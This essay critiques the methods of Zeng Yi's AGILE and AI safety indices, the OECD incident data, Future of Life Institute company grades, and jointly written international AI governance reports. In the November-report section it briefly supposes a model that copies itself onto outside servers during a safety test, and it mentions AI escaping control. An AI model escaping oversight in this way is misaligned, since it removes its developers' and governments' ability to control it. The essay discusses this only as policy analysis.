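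Where governments had an active AI policy or law, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that they were carrying it out in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, warns that counting policies and laws can create an illusion of progress.

AGILE's effectiveness pillar doesn't correct for this, because none of its 17 indicators measures whether a regulator investigated anyone or a company changed a product. Several measure public attitudes. China had the highest effectiveness score in 2024, at 82, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the BRICS countries' good results partly to high public trust. Trust can be a sign of good governance, but people may also trust AI because they have heard little about its failures. One measure of public discussion uses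 Google Trends, although Google's search engine is blocked in mainland China.

The measure of governance research has a different weakness: its search terms are very broad. Zeng and colleagues first identify AI papers by where they appeared or by technical terms in the title. They then count a paper as governance research if its title contains a word or phrase from a second list, which includes "privacy", "transparency" and "for human". Title searches are easy to run on hundreds of thousands of papers, but these terms can also match purely technical work. A paper on privacy-preserving training might present a new encryption method without discussing any rule or institution. "For human" would also match a title about software for human pose estimation, which locates a person's limbs in a picture.

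The choice of keywords affects the result. In the 2024 edition, 3% to 4% of AI papers dealt with governance. In the 2025 edition, which used a revised list, the share was 10.4% for 2020 and 14.4% for 2025. The new figure for 2020 is about three times the old one, so much of the apparent increase between editions comes from the method. The rise from 2020 to 2025 within the new edition is better evidence of growing interest, although it could partly reflect more technical work on privacy.

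These errors don't obviously favor China. The United States produced 28% of the governance papers and China 26%, and both countries have many engineers whose paper titles would match by accident.

### A state-funded team that ranks its own state

The national science grant that funded the 2025 edition also funded the first, in which the United States ranked highest. This is decent evidence that the funder didn't require a particular result. Much of the data comes from bodies that Zeng's team doesn't control, including the World Bank, the OECD and Stanford University. The team also reports findings unflattering to China, such as its relatively low score for overall governance readiness.

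Funding can still influence which questions researchers think of asking, and the choice of indicators can help a country even if nobody alters the data. A team in Beijing may readily count public acceptance of AI as a success but not think to ask whether citizens can challenge the state's own use of it. None of the indicators directly measures government surveillance.

Zeng helped write China's national AI principles, which creates a more specific conflict of interest because having such principles adds 3.6 points to a country's total score. The rule isn't unfair, since other governments get the same credit for theirs, but outside reviewers should probably handle that part of the scoring.

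The methods appendix describes no such review, and no test of how far the ranking depends on the team's choices. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical audit of how changes in the modelling affect that index's results. A similar test of AGILE could check whether China stays first when incidents get half the weight or the development pillar is left out. Zeng and colleagues refer readers to a website for their supporting data, so outsiders could attempt this.

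Rankings have political value even when they aren't meant to. When China came second in 2024, the news site Zawya ran the story under the headline *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance* and took the score as proof of "effective governance mechanisms". Few readers of such a headline will look up how effectiveness is defined in the index.

### China's place in other indices

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) lists several indices of this kind, including work by Stanford, Oxford Insights and Tortoise Media. Some emphasize investment and innovation, and others emphasize ethics, governance or skills. Two indices from 2026 are especially useful for checking AGILE, because one comes from another Chinese institution and the other starts from human rights.

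The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, also covers 40 economies. It gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The United States leads with 77.5 points, followed by China with 71.4 and France with 57.6.

The Fudan team's full report in Chinese, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping and describes its framework as closely in line with China's ideas on global AI governance. It counts open models and aid to developing countries under inclusiveness, where China ranks first with 75.1 points against 60.4 for the United States. China is also slightly ahead on responsibility, 78.0 to 77.2. The United States still ranks first overall, largely because it scores 95.9 for capability.

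Fudan's index comes from a Chinese institution and takes an openly Chinese perspective, yet it puts the United States first. This weakens the suspicion that AGILE's result simply reflects where its authors work. Part of the difference between the two results may come from how they weight AI incidents. Incidents make up about 4% of Fudan's total, a third of their weight in AGILE, so the large number of incidents in the United States lowers its score less.

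The Global Index on Responsible AI gives a very different picture. It covers 135 countries and leaves out patents, supercomputers and investment. Adams and colleagues examined whether policies are binding, whether governments carry them out, how civil society takes part, and wider conditions such as the rule of law. They also deducted points from 35 countries where they found credible evidence that the government uses AI in ways that seriously threaten human rights.

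No country in Asia and Oceania scored above 56.4. At least 16 European countries and one in South or Central America scored higher, so China ranked 18th at best. The United States could not have ranked higher than 18th either, because the higher of the two North American scores was 55.09. The United States still ranked above Nigeria, which came 38th with 45.93 points, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*.

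| Index | Countries | What it emphasizes | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE 2024 | 14 | Development and governance | 2nd (68.5) | 1st (72.3) |
| AGILE 2025 | 40 | Development and governance | 1st | 2nd |
| Fudan 2026 | 40 | Capability, responsibility, sharing and sustainability | 2nd (71.4) | 1st (77.5) |
| Responsible AI 2026 | 135 | Human rights and implementation | 18th or lower | 19th to 37th |

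This last index also has government funding. Its funders include public bodies in Canada and the United Kingdom, which have an interest in how their own countries score. Its creators acknowledge a weakness in the index, which is that a government that seriously misuses AI can still score fairly well on the other measures.

AGILE and the rights-based index differ mostly in what each team counts as good governance. In AGILE, a government gains points for building data centers and publishing a strategy, and loses points for AI surveillance of its citizens only if an incident database records it. The rights-based index gives no points for data centers and can penalize the surveillance.

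## Scoring countries on readiness for AI safety

In February 2025, between the two editions of AGILE, Zeng's team used the same framework to assess how prepared countries are for the dangers of AI. *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries from 0 to 100. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Peru came last with 15.8. The citation names the center and the Center for Long-term AI as issuing bodies.

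Unlike AGILE, this index devotes a pillar to existential risk, but the pillar has little effect on the ranking because every government scored zero for its planning.

### The six pillars

| Pillar | Dimensions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; AI safety incidents | A UN agency's cybersecurity index; the OECD's incident monitor |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks and laboratories | Public information |
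| Governance instruments | Laws; technical and policy frameworks | Public information |
| Research | Papers; patents | Publication and patent databases |
| International participation | Governments; industry; academia and civil society | Ten declarations, pledges and meetings |
| Existential safety | Government planning; company planning | The team's own assessment; company grades from the Future of Life Institute |

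Zeng and colleagues write that they don't want to sort countries into paragons and laggards, but they publish a ranked chart. It shows a large gap between the Netherlands, 12th with 40.2 points, and Argentina, 13th with 27.9. The remaining countries have such similar scores that a few points can change a country's rank considerably.

One of their main findings is that developed countries are generally better prepared. The top of the table fits this, but Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark all scored below India and Russia, and Denmark came 37th. Five months later, in the AGILE Index 2025, Zeng and colleagues named Denmark and Finland among the leaders in general readiness to govern AI.

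This is partly because the safety index gives marks for specifically national measures. It lists 17 countries with laws or frameworks on AI safety, and only three of them, France, Germany and the Netherlands, are in the European Union. The list contains no EU law, although the EU's AI Act had come into force in August 2024. AGILE, by contrast, gives a country full marks for implementing a regional law. Denmark also took part in none of the ten international activities, while the United States took part in all ten and China in seven.

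### What counts as AI safety

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the laws they found concern cybersecurity or information security. None of the 14 laws and bills in their appendix has AI in its title. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats, and the British one is the Online Safety Act. Such laws may well help against AI-assisted hacking or harmful content, but they do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

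The text mistakenly lists New Zealand among nine countries that have both a law and a framework. According to the appendix, New Zealand has only a framework, and the ninth country should be Singapore.

Nine countries had a national AI safety institution, and eight of them took the top eight places. The ninth was Argentina, with its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. For this unit, Zeng and colleagues cite a government announcement about new tools for fighting cybercrime, which suggests that the unit uses AI for policing and doesn't test AI systems for danger. If the unit earned Argentina full marks on the institutions pillar, and if the six pillars count equally as they do in AGILE, it supplied 16.7 of the country's 27.9 points. Without those points, Argentina would have finished below Peru.

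The research pillar has similar problems. China produced 28.8% of the AI safety papers and the United States 28.1%. Zeng and colleagues chose the search terms using an international report on AI safety and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. Alignment was one of the largest topics, but so was privacy and data security, much of which concerns present-day harms. For patents, they searched for "AI Safety" and "AI Security", and the second phrase could easily match patents for unrelated security products, such as smart burglar alarms.

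### How the existential safety pillar works

This pillar is supposed to measure whether governments and companies plan ahead for existential risk. Government planning counts for 60% and company planning for 40%:

pillar score = 0.6 × G + 0.4 × C

G and C are the scores for government and companies, each from 0 to 100. Zeng and colleagues marked planning as absent for all 40 governments, so G is zero for every country, and even a country with a perfect C would score only 40 overall.

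The paper doesn't describe the search or explain what a government would have to publish to earn points. The finding is plausible, since few governments had said much about human extinction by early 2025, but outsiders can't check it. With equally weighted pillars, every country lost ten points for lacking a full plan, so the finding doesn't affect their order. Ten more points for a full plan would have lifted South Korea from fourth place to first.

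All the differences on this pillar therefore come from the company grades, which Zeng and colleagues took from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The institute collected evidence on six companies and asked a panel of experts to grade them. Panelists with technical expertise graded existential safety, looking at each company's strategy for keeping advanced AI under control, its goals for AI capabilities, its safety research and its support for outside researchers.

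The reviewers found that no company had an official strategy for keeping advanced AI controllable and in line with human values. Anthropic got the best grade, a D+, because it showed a good understanding of problems such as deception by AI systems, though the reviewers thought its approach was unlikely to prevent the major risks of superintelligence. Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI had published neither plans nor technical research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, and all three got an F.

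### A worked example

The Future of Life Institute also published numerical scores, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Anthropic got 1.57, Google DeepMind 1.10, OpenAI 0.93, xAI 0.35, Meta 0.17 and Zhipu AI 0. Zeng and colleagues print only the letters, and they don't explain how they turned the letters into points or combined the scores of several companies from one country. A simple method is to average the companies' scores, divide by 4.3 and multiply by 100.

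The four American companies average 0.755, which gives the United States C = 17.6. Its pillar score is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 17.6, or about 7 out of 100. This score is divided by six, so it adds 1.2 points to the total.

| Country | Graded companies | Pillar score, by this method | Points added to the total | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta | 7.0 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
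| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | 10.2 | 1.7 | 74.6 |
| China | Zhipu AI | 0 | 0 | 72.7 |
| South Korea | None | 0 | 0 | 70.3 |

China ranked third of 40 countries despite scoring zero on this pillar, and South Korea ranked fourth. China's total was 72.7, so it must have averaged about 87 on the other five pillars. A reader who sees only the total could easily conclude that China was well prepared for every kind of AI risk.

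How company scores are combined also matters. If each country gets the score of its best company instead of the average, the American pillar score doubles to 14.6 and passes the British one.

The British score depends on treating Google DeepMind as a British company, although it belongs to the American company Alphabet. If it counted as American, the United Kingdom would lose 1.7 points and lead China by only 0.2. The index seems to treat Google DeepMind as British for one pillar but not for the participation pillar. On the participation pillar, Zeng and colleagues mark the United Kingdom as having no part in the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, although all six graded companies, including Google DeepMind, had signed them, according to the Future of Life Institute.

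A zero can also mean different things. Zhipu AI got one because reviewers looked for a plan and found none, while Peru got one because it had no company on the list. It is hard to see what a Peruvian company that only uses foreign models should have planned. For most countries, "not applicable" would have been more accurate.

### What the incident figures count

Half of the first pillar depends on recorded AI incidents, which count against a country as they do in AGILE. Zeng and colleagues report a rise from 366 incidents in 2022 to 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024. They describe this as an increase of 21.8 times, but the 2024 figure is 21.8 times the 2022 figure, which is an increase of 20.8 times. The 2024 data end in October. If they cover ten full months, the monthly average rose by about 145% between 2023 and 2024. The team later reported a smaller rise of 104% in AGILE, apparently from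 the same counts.

The numbers come from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which finds incidents in the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor groups articles about the same event and counts each group once. A crash that a hundred newspapers cover should therefore count as one event, but articles that appear more than four days later may create a second entry.

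Many of these events involve no actual harm. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes hazards, cases in which AI could plausibly cause harm but hasn't yet. Its entries for early December 2026 include a newspaper story in which Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, warns that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. The story counts as a hazard under the monitor's rules. Different software selected the events in 2024, but it also had a category for potential or hypothetical harm.

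OECD's *Event Registry data* describes that older software. It picked out the names in a sentence, such as "Tesla" and "Autopilot", and estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. In a test, 89% of the sentences it flagged described real incidents, and it found 90% of the sentences that did. But 245 of the 339 test examples described real incidents, a far higher share than in ordinary news, so a larger share of the sentences it flagged in use were probably false alarms. The system processed more than 150,000 English-language articles a day. If it relied on those alone, it would have missed failures reported only by the local press in Chinese or Korean.

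The growth in news coverage of AI also inflates these figures. The OECD itself points out that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. TIME reported that the separate AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit media reports, shows growth of about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That makes the 2024 figure 2.25 times the 2022 figure, about a tenth of the 21.8 ratio in the OECD data. Harm from AI very probably increased, but the OECD ratio is a poor estimate of how much.

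### Do 74% of incidents concern safety?

Zeng and colleagues state that about 74% of the incidents from 2019 to 2024 were directly related to AI safety. They got this figure by adding two of the OECD's categories, "robustness and digital security" with 7,038 incidents and "safety" with 2,965, and dividing the sum by the total of 13,469.

This is correct only if no incident falls into both categories, and there is good evidence that many do. Zeng and colleagues publish a chart with the size of all ten OECD categories, which add up to 42,012, or about three labels per incident. The method behind the 74% would put the three largest categories at 142% of all incidents. The chart may cover a slightly longer period than the yearly figures, but this can't explain such a large difference. The current monitor also puts both labels on single events, such as a December 2026 entry about criminals in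 Hungary who use AI to write phishing emails.

To find the real share, the team would have to subtract the overlap:

either category = robustness + safety − both

The published data don't give the overlap, but the share would be 52% (7,038 out of 13,469) if every "safety" incident were also a "robustness" incident, and 74% if none were. If the two labels were unrelated, about 63% of incidents would have at least one of them. The claim that most recorded incidents concern safety or security therefore holds, but 74% is the highest possible value and probably too high.

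The scoring also depends on how well software can label news stories. The OECD gives a precision of 57% for labeling the type of harm, far below its figure for detecting incidents. It gives no error rate for the ten categories that Zeng and colleagues used.

In the AGILE Index 2025, Zeng and colleagues attributed half of all incidents to three categories. This was apparently a share of labels, since the three largest categories in the February chart make up 46% of the labels. The 74% was a share of incidents, so anyone who compares the two figures could wrongly conclude that safety problems had become less common.

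The original counts may no longer be reproducible. Since November 2024, the OECD has used language models to select events, and it is also applying the new method to older entries. In early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,672 incidents and hazards. If that total still included all 13,469 from the safety index, the OECD would have added only about 250 a month since, compared with roughly 800 a month in 2024. It seems more likely that the new method removed or merged many of the old entries.

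### Company grades since 2024

Since the safety index came out, the Future of Life Institute has graded more companies in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The table gives the grades for existential safety.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D− | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D | D |
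| Meta | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

OpenAI improved, but new grades would barely change the country scores. China would have three companies with an F instead of one. France, which had no graded company, would now have a failing one, Mistral, and its score would stay at zero.

The institute now assesses companies' internal monitoring and control of AI systems instead of their capability goals, so small changes in the grades don't mean much. Other evidence suggests that companies' commitments have become weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their systems came close to specified danger levels.

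The 2026 reviewers also criticized Chinese companies for leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". This makes the zeros for government planning more worrying, because if companies are waiting for a state that has no plan, nobody in the country is working on existential safety.

Zeng was one of the seven reviewers in 2026 but was not on the 2024 panel. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps individual grades confidential. If his team used the new grades in another edition, the company scores would no longer come from a fully independent source, and some would determine the score of the country where the companies are based.

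### Governments and institutions since the index

The AGILE Index 2025 didn't update the existential safety scores, though it does include a count of papers on AI safety and security.

Governments have since acted on dangerous AI in ways that would be hard to score. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order shows that a government can stop a model quickly, but it isn't a strategy for existential risk. Zeng and colleagues never defined what would count as such a strategy, so it is unclear whether the order would raise the United States' score.

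Institutions are relatively easy to count, and the safety index credited China with a network founded in September 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI. Government-backed institutes for AI safety or security have also spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI.

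More institutes would raise scores under the index's rules, but wouldn't necessarily mean that governments care more about safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity doesn't contain the word "safety". A government could cut its institute's funding and ignore its advice, and still get full marks for having one.

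## Partnerships and jointly written reports

Zeng's team scores countries partly on whether they join international declarations and meetings, and it also tries to bring about such cooperation. Its two best-documented partnerships link Beijing with the University of Cambridge. In both, Zeng's partner is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. One is a small research centre whose dated activities run from 2019 to 2021. The other is a program of the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, and still produces reports.

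### The China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance

The plan for a joint China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance dates from April 2019. The centre's *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019) describes China and Britain as representatives of Eastern and Western culture that will face both similar and very different problems with AI. The founders planned to compare ethical principles from around the world and to build technical models for safe and ethical AI.

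The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance describes itself in almost the same words as the partnership with Cambridge, with "the World" in place of the two countries. Two of its three research plans also match the partnership's plans from 2019. The partnership may therefore have been the model for the center, which would fit the evidence that the center began after 2019.

Zeng and Huw Price launched the joint centre in Beijing on 4 November 2019. Its British partner is Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Price exchanged a memorandum of understanding with Cheng-Lin Liu, a vice-president of the Institute of Automation, and an official from the British embassy attended the ceremony. Price stepped back in 2021, and Ó hÉigeartaigh took over as co-director.

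The China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance lists six research fellows, all of whom work at the Institute of Automation, and six collaborating fellows from institutions in Britain, Hong Kong and mainland China. The two groups held workshops together in 2019, 2020 and 2021 and contributed to a policy dialogue between the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2021 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh founded a series of translations on AI ethics and governance.

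The main publication is a 2020 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Zeng and Zhe Liu on overcoming barriers to cross-cultural cooperation. It responds to the common description of AI as a race between superpowers with irreconcilable values. In its summary of the paper, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warns that this description could undermine cooperation, and that competitive pressure could then lead countries to underinvest in safety. The five researchers argue that misunderstanding explains more of the mistrust between regions than people often assume, and that countries can agree on practical rules while disagreeing about the values behind them.

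The second point seems stronger than the first, because two governments could agree to test whether models can help with biological weapons without sharing a theory of human rights. But misunderstanding can't explain everything. If Fung and Etienne are right that Chinese privacy rules leave the state with full access to personal data, a better translation would only make that disagreement clearer.

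It is unclear whether the joint centre is still active. Its latest listed activity is from 2021, but the World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (July 2025) still called Ó hÉigeartaigh the centre's co-director. The working relationship did continue, and three of the joint centre's collaborating fellows, Pascale Fung, Weiwen Duan and Vincent Müller, later appeared as experts or contributors in the program.

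### Two networks with little public record

The center names the AI for SDGs Cooperation Network as its other main partnership. The network promotes the use of AI to reach the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the targets that UN members have set for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. Zeng leads it, according to Responsible AI UK. The center gives no start date, members or results for the network in its account of its partnerships. According to an essay on the center's site, most uses of AI for the goals concern education and health care.

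Even less is public about the Defense AI and Arms Control Network, which the center doesn't mention when it describes its partnerships. Without a member list or a dated publication, there is no good reason to treat it as a functioning alliance.

### The World Internet Conference program

The World Internet Conference began in 2014 as an annual summit in the town of Wuzhen and became an international organization in July 2022. Its six founders include Alibaba, Tencent and GSMA, a global association of mobile operators. Two other founders, the China Internet Network Information Center and the national computer emergency response team, run or protect China's internet infrastructure.

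In 2024 the conference set up a committee on AI, with separate programs for standards, industry, and safety and governance. Zeng co-chairs the committee with the computer scientist Schahram Dustdar (China Daily, 2025) and leads the safety and governance program with Ó hÉigeartaigh. In July 2025 the program had 24 member organizations. Only three were clearly foreign: the Arab ICT Organization, the Cloud Security Alliance and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. The rest were mostly Chinese companies, universities and state bodies. Twelve invited experts, including members from Germany and Brazil, made the program more international.

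The program has released three reports, in April 2025, November 2025 and November 2026. Judged strictly by who issued them, none is the center's work. The World Internet Conference published the November 2025 report, and its main drafters signed on behalf of Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and the Key Laboratory. But the conference introduces Zeng first as the center's director, so the center gets some recognition.

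### The April 2025 report

The World Internet Conference released *Governing AI for Good and for All* (2025) in Hong Kong on 14 April 2025. The report covers AI for sustainable development, with an overview of progress and case studies from the conference's members. More than 30 experts had commented on a draft at a seminar in Beijing in March, according to China Daily (2025). The report came out less than four weeks later, so their comments probably couldn't have changed it very much.

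Its central worry is that the "digital divide", the gap between people with and without internet access, is turning into an "intelligence divide" between countries that can use AI and countries that can't. In its summary, the World Internet Conference's *WIC releases report on AI governance* (2025) lists three main recommendations:

- make AI for sustainable development more inclusive and give countries fairer access to it;
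- work with low- and middle-income countries on ways of building AI skills and institutions that they can afford and sustain;
- use existing multilateral bodies to do this.

On the day of the release, participants at a workshop in Hong Kong discussed how to carry out the recommendations. China Daily (2025) lists four priorities from the workshop. These priorities are close to the recommendations and have no budget or deadline.

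Exclusion from AI is a present-day problem, but it differs from a biased decision or a leaked medical record because the harm comes from lacking AI rather than from its failure, as when a farmer has no access to a weather model. The conference's summary doesn't mention catastrophic risk, which is surprising for a program with "safety" in its name and a co-leader from the field of existential risk, although the report's subject partly explains the omission.

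### The November 2025 report

The second report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, came out at the Wuzhen summit on 8 November 2025. It is much broader than the first and identifies four problems for international governance: dangerous technology, inequality between countries, too many uncoordinated actors, and geopolitics. An appendix contains 25 recommendations, each paired with a precedent from another field.

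| Subject | Recommendations | An example | Its precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and unpredictable research | 3 | A cross-border network that tracks new capabilities | Climate science panel |
| Misuse and everyday harms | 3 | Shared systems for tracing AI-generated content | International technical standards |
| Major global risks | 4 | Emergency protocols for halting dangerous work | World Health Organization's emergency committee |
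| Gaps between countries | 9 | Development funds for AI | Global Environment Facility |
| Roles of states, companies and others | 4 | Arbitration of disputes | World Trade Organization |
| Consensus through the UN | 2 | Talks between national leaders on the gravest risks | Climate science panel |

Inequality between countries gets the most recommendations by far. Some are fairly inventive. For example, Zeng and colleagues suggest that creditors could forgive part of a poor country's debt when it meets agreed targets for developing its AI skills and institutions. But a country too poor to meet the targets would keep its debt.

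Over time, the UN would get a new platform for AI with a mandate from the General Assembly. It could set standards, coordinate existing agencies and have some oversight power, and international conventions could gradually bind its members. Zeng and colleagues accept that AI is too different from nuclear power or aviation for governments to simply copy the institutions they built for those.

### Present-day harms in the November report

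Zeng and colleagues devote about two and a half pages to misuse and everyday harms, discussing fraud, invented statements attributed to politicians, discrimination in hiring and lending, and the use of personal data to profile and manipulate people. They cite an estimate that a deepfake attack (an attempted fraud with faked images, video or audio) happened every five minutes in 2024.

They propose a common system for classifying risks, shared methods for tracing synthetic content, and standard procedures for cross-border investigations. The last of these would probably help the most people soon. If a criminal in one country clones the voice of someone's daughter in another, police in the victim's country need a way to obtain the evidence before the criminal deletes it. Ordinary agreements between police forces could begin to provide this without waiting for a new UN body.

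Some of the statistics are weaker. The report cites a European cybersecurity agency's count of 11,079 attacks as a sign of the growing danger, but that count covers cyberattacks in general. It also uses the AGILE Index's count of AI incidents, which rose partly because news coverage of AI increased.

The text doesn't list government surveillance among the harms. Its discussion of privacy focuses on user profiling and manipulation, and the footnotes give the example of companies that charge some customers more than others. The AGILE Index also leaves out government surveillance, but the omission is harder to excuse in a text with foreign contributors, since privacy from the state is a major concern in Europe.

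### Catastrophic risk in the November report

Major global risks get about as much space as everyday harms. Zeng and colleagues state that AI may threaten international peace "and even human survival", and they link this danger to progress towards artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They describe failures of energy, transport and financial systems that spread across borders. They also warn that an autonomous weapon that escapes control could cause a miscalculation and rapid escalation, perhaps even to nuclear war.

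They make four recommendations:

- **Loss of control:** countries should agree on principles for trustworthy AI and on requirements for its use in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology.
- **Monitoring:** a mechanism open to all countries should test the most capable models and report dangers.
- **Resources:** international rules should cover computing power, data and open-source algorithms, to make misuse harder at its source.
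- **Emergencies:** countries should be able to act together quickly to suspend hazardous research, restrict money and technology, or stop a deployment.

The emergency proposal is the boldest of these because it allows for the possibility that governments might have to stop AI research. But it leaves out the details that would matter most in a crisis. Suppose a new model copied itself onto outside servers during a safety test. Somebody would have to decide whether this was an emergency, perhaps within hours, and the company's home government might disagree or want the model for itself. The precedent, the World Health Organization's emergency committee, offers little help because governments can ignore its advice.

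The proposal on resources fits awkwardly with the rest of the report. Zeng and colleagues want to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities by governing computing power, yet they strongly criticize export controls, an existing attempt to do this. They call these controls a zero-sum policy that hasn't stopped AI from spreading, and cite an American analysis of a US rule on chip exports. The two positions are compatible if the objection is to one country deciding alone. But the UN would then need a way to decide who gets how many chips, and the report doesn't offer one.

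### The case for a network and for helping poorer countries

The center argues for cooperation in essays on its website. *Weaving a global network of AI governance* argues that AI is developing too fast for existing rules and has created more problems than society can solve in time. But negotiations between nearly 200 countries are slower than national lawmaking, so speed alone isn't an obvious reason for international governance. The November report acknowledges that such talks take years while AI changes within months.

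A network of regulators who share information would suit this problem better than a treaty. If testers in Singapore found that a popular model gave dangerous chemical advice, regulators in Kenya could use the finding the next day without repeating the tests. Zeng and colleagues similarly propose shared testing tools, one of the more practical ideas in the report.

One argument for capacity-building, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions, is fairness. According to the November report, 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven recent governance initiatives, and only seven took part in all of them. Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and a graphics processor there often costs 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income, as in a developed country.

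Zeng and colleagues also make a safety argument, which they call the "barrel effect". A barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, and one poorly regulated country could likewise expose all the others. This is convincing for fraud, since criminals can move to wherever the police are weakest, but less so for the most advanced models, because very few countries have the companies and chips to build them. A well-trained regulator in a small country can't do much about a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, at least until such models become cheap enough to build anywhere.

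### How close the case is to official Chinese proposals

The center's position on capacity-building is very close to the government's. The center devotes a post to the "Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All", which Foreign Minister Wang Yi introduced at a UN meeting initiated by China and Zambia. The title of the April 2025 report also includes the phrase "for Good and for All".

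The November report also repeats official language. Its last part is about "a community with a shared future for humankind", a standard phrase of Chinese foreign policy. Its call for global solutions resembles the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published less than four months earlier. That plan describes AI as an international public good that needs "global solidarity".

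The overlap extends to catastrophic risk. Zeng and colleagues credit China's national safety framework and action plan with proposing guidelines for trustworthy AI to address loss of control, then recommend such principles to the world. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) continues this approach with a principle on preventing loss of control, an appendix on trustworthy AI, and a preface that warns about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or manage. Chinese researchers who raise these dangers are therefore not challenging the government.

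The November report only partly matches China's position. It mentions China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization with approval, but Zeng and colleagues would give the central role to a UN platform, with public reviews of whether each country, including China, keeps its commitments.

Official plans are also hard to compare in detail because they leave much unspecified. Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety in China, found detailed safety proposals in the 2025 action plan but considered its implementation unclear. Its newsletter, *Special Edition*, also described the details and timeline of the cooperation organization as vague.

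### What a list of contributors can show

The November report names 76 people. Twelve of them belong to organizations outside mainland China and Hong Kong, including the computer scientist Wendy Hall in Southampton, Müller in Erlangen-Nürnberg, Anna Abramova in Moscow and Edson Prestes in Brazil. The 76 include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, which all develop AI models in China, but no one from a Western developer of leading models.

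The writing group was less international than the list of contributors, as all 14 members came from Zeng's institutions, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the conference itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the second author, wasn't in the group. Drafting by one team is normal for a long report and makes the text more consistent, but it also meant that the foreign contributors were mostly reacting to someone else's framework.

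Participants at a seminar in June 2025 were able to comment on the report before it was published. They recommended different responses to different levels of risk and a close link with the Sustainable Development Goals. The World Internet Conference (2025) promised to work such feedback into the text. The published report proposes separate talks for routine and grave risks, but an earlier draft may already have contained this proposal.

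A jointly written report can show which wording named people were willing to be associated with. This is useful when they come from countries that distrust each other. It suggests, for instance, that staff at large Chinese technology companies find the phrase "human survival" acceptable. But being named in a report doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. The list of names combines the program's members and invited experts with people who "provided contents or comments", so a listed person may have written a whole section or sent one critical email.

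China Daily (2025) reported that experts unanimously acknowledged the report's integrity and constructiveness. That claim came from the organizers, and experts can find a report constructive while rejecting many of its proposals. It is also often unclear how much of a paper with many signatories each of them supports. Zeng also signed a paper by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation. That paper proposes that a core group of leading AI countries lead the main talks, whereas the November report calls for all countries to participate equally.

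The November report lists 76 people, but apparently none of them caught an error in its investment figures. Citing Stanford's AI Index, the report puts private AI investment in 2024 at $10.91 billion in the United States and $930 million in China. Both amounts are a tenth of the correct figures, probably because of a slip in converting Chinese number units. The ratio between the two countries is unaffected.

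A report like this can't show that anyone will act on it, because the contributors didn't commit their employers or governments to anything. Alibaba Cloud's staff helped with the report, which recommends that companies disclose the possible impacts of their systems and assess their risks, but the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F for existential safety in the summer of 2026. Better evidence of influence would be a company citing the report in a new safety plan, or a government proposing one of the 25 recommendations at the UN.

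### Scientific exchange or support for diplomacy

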